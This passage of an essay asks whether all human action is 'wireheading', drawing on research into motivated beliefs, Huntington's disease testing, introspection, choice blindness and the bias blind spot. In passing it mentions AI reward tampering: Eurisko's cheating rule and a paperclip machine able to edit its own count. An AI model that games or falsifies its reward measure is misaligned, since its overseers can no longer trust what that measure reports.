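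If she glows after a real dinner, the odds become 1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so she should be 80% sure that she values such evenings. Wireheading corrupts this evidence. If someone secretly switched on her button during the meal, she would have glowed whatever her values were, so the odds are 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 and the glow is no evidence about her values. But since she doesn't know about the button, she'll become 80% sure anyway.

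A person who does know about the interference can allow for it. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a sequel from the same year, Wentworth and Lorell compare this to watching an unfamiliar object on television. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, we assume the television is faulty, not that half the object has become a blue square, because we know televisions often fail this way. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush can conclude that the drug is disturbing his rewards, not that his values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell note that their model closely resembles the one Everitt and Hutter designed for machines, which also learns from reward but has no incentive to fake it.

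This explains some of the puzzling cases. Once a wound has been treated, the patient no longer needs the evidence that a painkiller destroys, but a patient with an unexplained stomach ache needs it badly. A reader's tears don't mislead her about the world, because she knows what caused them.

A commenter on the sequel objects that not everyone treats a drug rush as a fault. Some people say they love the drug and want more. The commenter thinks they differ from others mainly in whether they like the idea of themselves taking it. In this view, someone who finds that idea shameful will describe the urge as an intrusion, and may mistake his concern about what others would think for his true values. The commenter also describes someone who takes an allergy pill and gets more and more tired. At first he may blame the pill, but eventually he just says he's tired and goes to bed.

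Two people could therefore have the same feelings and the same facts, and still disagree about which feelings reveal their values. A supporter of the theory can reply that data often leave some uncertainty. Even if we knew the speed of every particle in a gas, we would still have a very slight statistical uncertainty about its temperature. This is a fair point about evidence in general, but people's disagreements about whether to spend their lives in an experience machine are much larger than that.

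Wentworth and Lorell also have to distinguish corrupted evidence from a real change in values. They treat ageing and pregnancy as real changes because a person's rewards are consistently different for a long time afterwards. But an electrode that ran for twenty years would also make a person's rewards consistently different. To say that pregnancy changes a person's values while the electrode only hides them, we need an independent reason to treat the electrode as a fault.

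The theory also assumes that people value something besides the feeling. If Anna ultimately wants only the glow, then the glow is what she wants, rather than evidence that she is getting it. So Wentworth and Lorell don't refute psychological hedonism, but they offer another explanation of why people pay so much attention to how things feel, without relying on premise 1. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that even the brain's representations of reward and expected value give an incomplete account of what a person values, which is a further reason not to equate values with reward.

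### Which test to use

Interference is the most important criterion for deciding what counts as wireheading. It explains why the rigged barometers, Eurisko's cheating rule and Anna's button seem to belong together, though they have little else in common. It needs Armstrong's condition that the measure becomes less accurate, since otherwise putting on glasses would count as wireheading. If illness had stopped someone's feelings from responding to her friends, an antidepressant that lets her enjoy them again may be more like the glasses than the button.

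By this test, Anna's dinner is not wireheading, whether or not hedonism is true. Even if she cooks only for the glow, she is like the agent that walks to the dispenser when it could have stepped on the tile. So premise 3 is false by this test, and the universal claim fails.

But in deciding whether someone should stop, interference is a poor guide. The person's own goals matter most, because they distinguish a patient who takes morphine after an operation from one who gives up her family to keep stimulating her brain. Loss of control matters more to a doctor or a relative, who may need to step in even if the patient says she is happy. Evolution helps explain why brains can be tricked this way, but it gives people no reason to avoid contraception or sweeteners.

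A glass of wine before dinner interferes slightly with Anna's feelings, and she probably has no reason to mind. If she drinks the whole bottle, she may go to bed as pleased as she would have been after a good evening, without noticing that one of her friends was close to tears.

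## Do people hold beliefs because the beliefs feel good?

Anna could overlook her friend's tears without drinking anything. Suppose she notices that he has gone quiet and tells herself that he's only tired. She goes to bed pleased because she has changed her estimate of the evening instead of improving the evening. This is similar to the paperclip machine's option of editing its own count of paperclips. Heinisch, who proposed one of the broader definitions of wireheading, wondered whether self-serving biases were a weak form of it.

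A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds partly because holding it feels good or spares her discomfort. If such beliefs are common, they are a better example for the modest claim than gambling is, because nearly everyone would hold them and they don't require a special setting like a casino.

### What a belief is worth

Economists usually treat beliefs as tools for making decisions. On that view, free information can't make anyone worse off, because a person can ignore whatever she has no use for. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein describe a newer approach based on *belief-based utility*, the pleasure or pain people get directly from what they believe, whether or not it's true. Bentham's list of pleasures had already included those of memory, imagination and expectation. These feelings can be strong. In one experiment, some people waiting for an electric shock dreaded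 it so much that they chose to get a stronger one straight away.

Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that evolution made it pleasant to believe that others think well of us because people who enjoy that belief will try to make it true. But people can also imagine that they are respected without doing the work of earning respect. Sharot, Rollwage and colleagues propose in *Why and when beliefs change* (2021) that a belief's value depends on both the feelings it brings and outside results such as money, and that only some of these depend on the belief being accurate.

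*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) provides a model for comparing the comfort a belief gives with the harm it does. The model concerns Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about twenty years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and a blood test shows for certain whether they did.

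Suppose Ruth's father had the disease. To use made-up numbers, her later life will be worth 10 points if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. In either case, she loses 4 points if she has made the wrong plans, such as saving for an old age she won't have. Until she finds out whether she has the disease, she also gets half a point of comfort for every point she expects later.

| | Comfort while waiting | Later life, on average | Total |
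|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Skips it and believes she is healthy | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Skips it and accepts that her risk is 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The test would improve Ruth's plans by 2 points on average but reduce her comfort by 2.5 points, so she is better off skipping it and believing that she is healthy. By the same arithmetic, she should keep believing this until her real risk reaches about 94%. If comfort counted for 0.3 of a point instead of 0.5, taking the test would be the better choice, but only by 6.5 points to 6, and a small inconvenience could still put her off.

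Oster and colleagues say that people may come to believe they are healthy by ignoring signs that they aren't. They don't assume that anyone simply decides to believe it, which would be impossible.

### Refusing the test

Their data come from a study that followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. All had a close relative with the disease, usually a parent, and none had taken the test when they joined. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, but only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before showing symptoms. When the researchers asked people at the start why they hadn't taken it, 60% said a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason, and 20% said the cost was.

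About every nine months, examiners looked for signs of the disease without knowing who had the gene, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying it. As the real chance rose towards 100%, the average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Even when an examiner saw unmistakable signs, untested people put their chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

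Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. People who were unsure whether they had the gene retired at the same rate as people who were sure they didn't, while people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire. That might be sensible if retiring too early were much worse than retiring too late, but when Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which was worse, the answers split evenly.

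*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) offers a different explanation for some of the optimism. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own disabilities. Patients overrate their own abilities but rate other people's accurately. In one study of people who already knew they had the gene, and so had no comforting uncertainty to protect, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. The model also implies that as symptoms get worse, fewer people should say they have no chance of having the disease, but in the data that answer was most common among those with the most visible symptoms.

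This objection is strong for the people whose estimates were most distorted. People with few symptoms were only mildly optimistic, estimating their risk at about 40% on average when it was really about 50%. But brain damage can't explain why people who didn't carry the gene also avoided the test. The study is therefore good evidence that people avoid information for comfort, and weaker evidence that they believe comforting falsehoods. Someone who avoids the test may still be honest with herself about her risk.

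Investors seem to avoid information too. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reports a 2009 study by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, which found that investors looked up their portfolios online much more on days when the market was up. An investor who stays away after a fall probably knows that she has lost money, so she is mainly avoiding the exact figure and how unpleasant it would be to see it. If she isn't planning to sell for twenty years, not looking may do her no harm.

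### Good news and bad news

To test whether people distort beliefs as well as avoid information, researchers have to give them news and see how their beliefs change. In an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011), people estimated how they ranked within a group for intelligence and for attractiveness. The researchers then told each person whether she ranked above or below another member chosen at random, and asked her to estimate again. They rewarded accurate estimates.

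By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with no idea of her rank should move her average estimate from the 50th percentile to about the 67th after good news and to about the 33rd after bad. Eil and Rao's participants came close to this after good news but moved too little after bad. At the end, those who had come to think well of themselves would pay to learn their true rank, while the others would pay to avoid learning it. Möbius and colleagues found the same asymmetry in an experiment on intelligence.

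The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their chance of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected.

Critics think statistics alone could produce this result. Suppose Maria believes 40% of people get a certain illness, and puts her own risk at 20% because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true figure is 30%. This is good news, and if she still thinks her risk is half the average, she should lower her estimate to 15%. But an experimenter who compares the 30% with Maria's 20% will count it as bad news and conclude that she responded by becoming more optimistic. With enough people like Maria, a group with no bias will seem to ignore bad news.

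Shah and colleagues (2016), in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, raised several problems of this kind and showed that simulated reasoners with no bias could produce the same pattern. Sharot's group replied that the asymmetry survives when they correct for these problems. The criticism has less force against Eil and Rao, who compared each answer with Bayes' rule, but later such experiments have also given mixed results. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared news about people's abilities or earnings with news they had no reason to care about. He found much the same departures from Bayes' rule in every case, which wishful thinking can't explain.

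More convincing evidence comes from experiments that give people a reason to want something to be true and change nothing else. Bénabou and Tirole describe one in which pairs of people read the same file about a traffic accident and predicted what the judge had awarded. One person in each pair would argue for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. When they learned their roles before reading the file, their predictions differed widely, with each side favouring itself, although they earned money for accuracy. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was much smaller.

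However, believing in her case may also make an advocate more persuasive, so her bias may not come from comfort. Some writers think people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that this probably doesn't explain most everyday cases. It gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who knows he should go to bed. He tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter, although there is nobody else he needs to persuade.

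Guy Mayraz also ran an experiment with no audience. He randomly assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards whichever price would benefit them, which looks like plain wishful thinking.

Not all motivated beliefs are pleasant. Bénabou and Tirole point out that a good student may persuade herself that her past exams were easy, to make herself work harder for the next one. She gives up some pride to get a better result, so it's hard to say she holds the belief because it feels good.

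### Rewarding thoughts

These experiments suggest that wishes affect beliefs but don't explain how. The Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the brain sometimes trains thoughts the way it trains actions. If a lion mauls you somewhere, it's useful for your brain to make you less likely to go back. But if your brain applied the same rule to eyesight, it would learn not to recognise lions, because recognising one is unpleasant, and a lion would soon eat you. The post concludes that reward must train the parts of the brain that choose actions, but not the parts that work out what is there.

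Some activities are both actions and ways of finding something out, such as turning your head to look at a yellowish blob in the corner of your eye. A man who suspects that he is behind on his taxes has to open his accounts to check. Opening them has felt bad before, so he puts it off, and the problem gets worse. The post suggests that reward may partly train how people think about taxes or politics. It can't train this thinking completely, or the man could train himself to feel certain that he had paid, and no letter from the tax office would ever change his mind. But even a slight effect could teach him to avoid checking his accounts.

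The post describes this as speculation and doesn't identify which brain regions work in which way. One reader replied that the brain learns something like a map of how good each situation is, then acts by finding which direction leads to a better one. If so, the bad feeling that follows recognising a lion needn't discourage the brain from recognising it, because the map has to show the lion before it can show that running away is an improvement.

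In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter imagines a poor man who would get the same relief from changing his beliefs as from changing his circumstances. He can work hard for more money or, much more easily, decide that the rich have all sold out and that poverty makes him a good person. Another commenter asks whether people can stop feeling bad by adopting a theory, or whether they solve their problems because they can't. Both probably happen, since a theory may ease the man's envy but won't do much for his hunger.

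### What keeps comforting beliefs in check

Hunger is one of several limits on believing whatever feels good. Most false beliefs about food, traffic and money harm people fairly quickly, and comfort has more influence on beliefs where the harm is small or comes late. Overrating one's looks does almost no harm. Ruth's mistaken plans might harm her a great deal, but not for years.

People also have to hide what they are doing from themselves. If Anna knew that she had invented her friend's tiredness to sleep well, the idea would hardly comfort her. Bénabou and Tirole say that a very weak excuse is often enough for people to deceive themselves, and being clever doesn't always prevent it. In research they cite, people who did best on tests of careful reasoning were less biased than others on neutral questions but more biased on charged ones such as gun control.

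A person gains less than it seems from misremembering failures as successes if she knows she does it. Suppose that half of Anna's dinners go badly, and that she remembers half of those as having gone well. Out of 100 dinners, 50 go well, 25 go badly and she remembers them correctly, and 25 go badly but she remembers them as having gone well. Only 50 of her 75 happy memories are true, so if she knows this about herself, she should be only 67% confident in each of them. Her average confidence that a dinner went well, across all 100, is then 75 × 2/3 ÷ 100, or 50%, the same as if she had remembered every dinner correctly.

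If her comfort rises in proportion to her confidence, she gains nothing on average by fooling herself, and she will still make worse decisions, such as serving the same bad soup again. Bénabou and Tirole reach the same result for the general case. So even by a hedonist's standards, self-deception benefits only people who don't fully notice it, or who gain more comfort from a little hope than they lose from an equal amount of doubt.

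### How much of this is wireheading?

Some motivated beliefs count as wireheading if wireheading means making a measure less accurate to get a better reading. The traffic-case advocates and Mayraz's farmers shifted their estimates of a fact without changing the fact. Avoiding information is less clear, because an investor who doesn't open her account leaves the measure unread but doesn't falsify it. If she then assumes that her investments are doing well because she has seen no bad news, she is doing something very close to wireheading, since her estimate no longer depends on the account's actual value.

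This supports the modest claim well. The effects are often small, and some of the best-known experiments are disputed, but it would be surprising if nobody ever adjusted a belief for comfort. Whether a person should stop is a separate question. Oster and colleagues think refusing the test can be the right choice for someone like Ruth, since the comfort is real and there is no cure.

These experiments are far from enough to establish the universal claim. We can call a belief distorted only by comparing it with what the evidence supports, and the people in these experiments mostly followed the evidence. In another study that Bénabou and Tirole describe, students learned the true average earnings of graduates in different subjects. Those who had guessed $1,000 too low raised their forecasts of their own earnings by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high lowered theirs by $159. The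 smaller response to bad news looks like wishful thinking, but wishful thinking alone wouldn't have led students to lower their forecasts.

Comforting beliefs also depend on this respect for evidence. Anna's story about her tired friend comforts her only because she thinks it's true, and she needs comforting only because she cares how he is. A hedonist can reply that people value accuracy only because mistakes hurt later. Even if that's right, someone who faces bad news to avoid worse pain is keeping her beliefs accurate, not tampering with them.

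## Does calling one's own actions wireheading make self-knowledge more accurate?

Anna's story about her tired friend comforted her because she didn't notice that she was telling it for comfort. If she had been used to thinking of her own actions as wireheading, she might have become suspicious sooner. So the claim that all human action is wireheading might be worth believing as a way to counter self-flattery, even for someone who isn't sure it's true.

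Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they taught people to see their actions as wireheading and then checked whether those people understood their motives better. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from studies of how people explain their own choices.

### What the label might do

People often have several true reasons for what they did, and they tend to mention the most flattering one. A man who corrects a colleague's figures in a meeting can truthfully say that they were wrong. If he asks himself what feeling he got from correcting her, he may remember how much he enjoyed it, and that he didn't correct a friend who made the same mistake a week earlier.

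The label can also help people predict what will distract them. If someone works on a project partly for a feeling, anything that provides the feeling with less effort will compete with the project. A woman writing a novel can describe it at parties and get some of the admiration she hoped the book would bring. If she thinks of these conversations as a minor form of wireheading, she can predict that she'll write less after a week of parties, and then check whether she does.

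Calling one's own actions wireheading may also make cravings easier to notice. A man who keeps playing a computer game at ten in the evening might tell himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, which sounds like a judgement about the game. If he calls his wish to keep playing a pull towards reward, he may recognise it as an urge. Recognising the urge might not be enough to stop him, though, since people with addictions can crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy.

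But these people need only the modest claim that some everyday behaviour is wireheading. The man in the meeting learns something because he can compare what he did with what he would have done if he had cared only about the figures. If he thought he did everything for a feeling, he wouldn't learn anything about that meeting in particular from his enjoyment.

### How well do people know why they act?

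The wireheading label would be most useful if people were often wrong about their motives. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

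Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by consulting a theory of what would plausibly have influenced them. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected students, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the others seem to have learned nothing about its influence on them by reading it.

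This is a good reason to distrust flattering explanations, but also a problem for anyone who hopes to replace them with the universal claim. If people explain themselves by consulting a theory, a new theory will change what they report without necessarily teaching them anything about their motives. Anna might sincerely say that she cooked for the glow, but that report would be no better evidence than her old one. *The limits of introspection*, an online essay, cites Nisbett and Wilson's work to support the idea that people make up their own goals as they go along. If that's right, Anna may be making up her selfish goals as well as her generous ones.

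The same doubt applies to Hibbard, who looked at his own motives and found that they were about the world, and to a convinced hedonist who looks inward and finds a desire for pleasure. We can't settle the matter by asking them to look again.

A theory can also lead people to look in the wrong place. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The researchers asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and participants kept denying that the other people had influenced them. Someone who looked for the feeling behind her failure to help might have named fear or embarrassment and overlooked the number of bystanders.

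Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' explanations. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision and told them to pay attention.

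*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, while introspection is about the decision process itself. A similar distinction applies to premise 1, which is about what people aim at, since people can be badly wrong about what influenced them and still know their aim. The shoppers were wrong about what made them favour the pair on the right, but they were presumably correct that they were trying to pick the best stockings. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that they may have held off choosing until they had looked at every pair, as careful shoppers do.

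### The wrong photograph

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it may be the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They began their own attempt with a card trick.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once. Counting people who mentioned it later raised the figure to no more than 26%.

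Many people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. On average, people's explanations after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of their real choices. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computer version of the experiment in Singapore that partly replicated the result. People noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. Their preferences shifted towards the faces they had been told they chose, though only for minutes rather than days. This suggests that a false account of one's own choice can briefly become slightly more accurate.

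But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a version with colour photographs on 41 people. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, they correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils also widened more after swaps, including unreported ones. Nine of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

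With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the explanation that people were afraid to say something odd was going on. Some people in these experiments probably miss the swap and others probably notice it but are too polite to say so, in proportions that depend on the pictures and the procedure.

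Politeness doesn't make their explanations any more trustworthy. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing photographs they knew they hadn't chosen. If people can produce a reason so easily when an experimenter asks for one, Anna shouldn't trust a reason for her own actions just because it comes to her easily, whether it is flattering or cynical.

### When people get it right

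*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for introspection. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted their choices.

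A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who had read a description of the homes task guessed 0.44 on average. The researchers also paid observers to work out each person's weights from that person's choices. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so those people probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

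The people in these studies were worse at saying how they had combined the features into a decision. Only about a third of those choosing homes described their method completely correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. The researchers had also told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and people don't usually pay that kind of attention when they invite friends to dinner.

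Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to predict who would do well from questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, among other measures, but none of these predicted accuracy. This is a reason for caution when someone finds the universal claim eye-opening, because feeling that one has discovered one's real motives may have little to do with being right about them.

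Even an accurate report of this kind doesn't reveal ultimate motives. Anna may know that she chose her flat mainly for the kitchen without knowing whether she wants the kitchen so that her friends will eat well or so that she'll feel good when they do. The researchers couldn't find out with their method either, unless some of her choices had involved a trade-off between these two goals.

### Does knowing about a bias correct it?

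A person who accepts that all human action is wireheading has a general theory of how her motives mislead her. Research on other biases suggests that this theory may not help her much in particular cases.

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports surveys in which people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected those ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

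Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people and again found the blind spot. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was large, about one standard deviation. People also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the original study hadn't found. That gap was only about a third as big, so general vanity doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

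Pronin (2007) gives two further reasons for the blind spot. People look for bias in themselves by introspection, but bias mostly operates without their awareness, so they find nothing and conclude that they aren't biased. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased.

Belief in the universal claim could follow the same pattern. Like the essayist who accused readers of lying to themselves about pleasure, a believer may attribute other people's disagreement to self-deception and never ask what feeling she gets from thinking she isn't fooled.

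She can reply that the universal claim includes her. But the people in the follow-up study also knew that the description was about them. Admitting to a bias in general is easier than admitting that it has just affected a particular judgement. Someone can agree that all human action is wireheading and still be angry when a friend suggests that she organised the charity dinner to be admired.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training, computer games and videos, designed to reduce several biases, including the blind spot. Both worked, and the benefits were still measurable at least two months later. The games, in which players made biased judgements and then got feedback on them, generally worked better than the videos. However, people with a stronger blind spot are less receptive to training against other biases, according to Scopelliti and colleagues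 (2015), as cited in LMU Pressbooks' textbook chapter *10.2 Judgement and Decision Making*.

Feedback on ultimate motives is much harder to provide. A trainer can show someone the true length of a river if she misjudged it because the question mentioned a misleading number, but nobody can show Anna whether she cooked for her friends or for the good feeling it gave her. She may therefore apply the universal claim to herself for years without finding out when it was wrong.

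### What believing in self-interest does

The universal claim could also make people worse judges of motives by leading them to see selfishness where there is little. Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, found that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In one of their studies, students said whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15, and guessed how many of their fellow students would agree. They expected payment to nearly double the number of students willing, but it made a fairly small difference to what students said they would do.

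The students' guesses may have been closer to people's actual behaviour than they look, because people may say they would give blood for free and then not turn up. Someone who has learned to ask "what's in it for them?" may well think of the $15 first, even though hedonism doesn't imply that money matters a lot, since a hedonist can say that free donors want to feel generous.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan raised a more worrying possibility in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). Economics courses often assume that people act from self-interest, and they suspected that learning this assumption makes students more self-interested. They had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Economics students betrayed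 their partner about 60% of the time, compared with about 39% for other students.

Selfish people may simply be more likely to choose economics. To address this, Frank and his colleagues compared students at different stages of their degrees. They also asked students at the beginning and end of a term how honestly they would behave if, for example, they found a lost envelope of money. They concluded that training in economics probably made some difference.

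Others disagreed. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left actual envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, and students in economics classes returned them more often than students in other classes. Frey and Meier (2003) studied donations by students at the University of Zurich. Some economics students were less generous, but the difference existed before they had taken the courses, so Frey and Meier attributed it to who chose the subject. It therefore remains unclear whether learning a theory of self-interest makes people more selfish.

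Calling one's own actions wireheading might make self-knowledge more accurate by changing one's motives to fit the label. A student who came to believe that she was selfish, and became selfish as a result, would end up with an accurate view of herself, but she would have learned nothing about her earlier motives.

People may also differ more than the universal claim allows. A commenter in the online discussion *why no wireheading* suggests that people probably have different values on the matter. If some people care about bliss above everything else and others don't, a theory that gives everyone the same answer will keep them from finding out which group they belong to.

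### Checking how happy you are

If Anna became convinced that she gives dinners for the glow, she might start checking during the meal whether she feels it. Some research suggests that checking could spoil the glow.

Mauss and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, had some women read a fake newspaper article about the importance of being happy, while others read an article that didn't mention happiness. The women then watched either a happy or a sad film clip. After the happy clip, those who had read about the importance of happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. After the sad clip, the article made no difference. In a separate survey, women who valued happiness more also reported lower well-being, but only if their lives had been fairly free of stress. Perhaps people with an obvious reason to be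 unhappy don't blame themselves for it.

Later work suggests that the effect of pursuing happiness depends on how people pursue it. Ford and colleagues (2015) found that people who were more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, possibly because people there pursue it in more social ways. Zerwas and colleagues (2024) separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough, and found that only the worrying was associated with lower well-being. These studies are mostly correlational, so unhappiness may also cause the worrying.

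None of this shows that the universal claim is false, since people could pursue happiness and be bad at getting it. The people in these studies also didn't learn a theory of motivation. But the claim directs attention to one's own feelings, and judging those feelings while having them is likely what does the harm, so Anna would probably do better to wait until the next morning to wonder about her motives.

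### An anonymous gift

Suppose Omar has given £200 to his old school and wonders why. He suspects he wanted people to see him as generous, but he would like to think he wanted the school to mend its roof. On the donation form, he chose not to have the school print his name.

The claim that all human action is wireheading doesn't help a donor interpret his own giving. A donor who accepts it can attribute a public gift to the pleasure of being admired and an anonymous one to the private pleasure of being modest, so neither gift is evidence about his motive.

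A more specific hypothesis does better. Suppose that donors who want to be seen give anonymously 10% of the time, and donors who want the result do so 60% of the time. These figures are invented. If Omar starts out thinking that the two motives are equally likely:

odds after an anonymous gift = 1 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

The odds that he wanted the result are now 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If he had let the school print his name, the odds would have been 0.4 / 0.9, or 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The hypothesis is useful because his estimate would have changed whether he gave anonymously or under his name.

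An anonymous donor can still have a selfish motive. Donors who want a private glow may also give anonymously 60% of the time. In that case, Omar's gift doesn't change the odds that he wanted the glow rather than a mended roof, and he needs to look at something else he did. A year later, the school may publish a report on how it spent the money. Omar has a reason to read it if he wants the roof mended, because he could use it to decide whether to give again or complain. Wanting only the glow would give him a reason to leave it unread, like the investors who don't look at their accounts after the market falls.

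He should be careful about running this test on purpose. Once he knows that anonymous gifts count in his favour, he may give anonymously to think well of himself, which makes the gift much weaker evidence. What he did before he started wondering about his motives is more informative. He also can't multiply the odds by six for each new gift, since a man who always ticks the same box may be doing it out of habit.

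### Two questions

Omar's problem suggests two questions that anyone can ask about a particular action. Would I want the feeling without the result, and would I want the result without the feeling?

| | Would want the result without the feeling | Wouldn't want the result without the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| **Would want the feeling without the result** | Wants both | Mostly wants the feeling |
| **Wouldn't want the feeling without the result** | Mostly wants the result | Wants the two together, or neither |

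A man in a hot bath probably belongs in the top right. He would happily have the warmth and relaxation without the bath, and he wouldn't take the bath if he felt nothing from it. Tom, who bought life insurance for his children, probably belongs in the bottom left. Someone who plays chess with her brother may belong in the bottom right, because she wouldn't want just to imagine the games and wouldn't play if she stopped enjoying them. The universal claim would put everyone in the top right, so these questions can at least produce an answer that contradicts it.

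But a "yes" to the first question is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people would accept a good mood if they could have it without giving anything up, as many said they would accept the experience pill, but this doesn't mean they did everything that day for the sake of a good mood. Anna could learn more by asking which she would keep if she had to choose between the glow and her friends' good evening.

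A "yes" to the second question can mislead too, because someone may want the result as a means to a different feeling. Omar might want the roof mended even if he felt no pride in it, but only because his daughter goes to the school and he is tired of hearing her complain about the leak. He would then have to ask the same questions about the peace and quiet.

The biggest weakness is that Anna's answers are themselves reports about her motives. She may say what sounds plausible or decent, as the readers of Updike's novel gave plausible explanations about the crib. She will do better to remember what she did when her feelings didn't match the result. Perhaps a friend once praised a dinner that she knew had made him ill. If she was relieved that he hadn't complained and served the same fish again, that is uncomfortable evidence that she cared more about feeling good than about feeding him well,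 whereas throwing out the recipe would be evidence that she cared about the result.

The questions are also useful while there is still time to act on the answers. When Anna tells herself that her quiet friend is only tired, she can ask whether she'd want to keep thinking the evening went well if he was in fact miserable. If she wouldn't, she can ring him in the morning.
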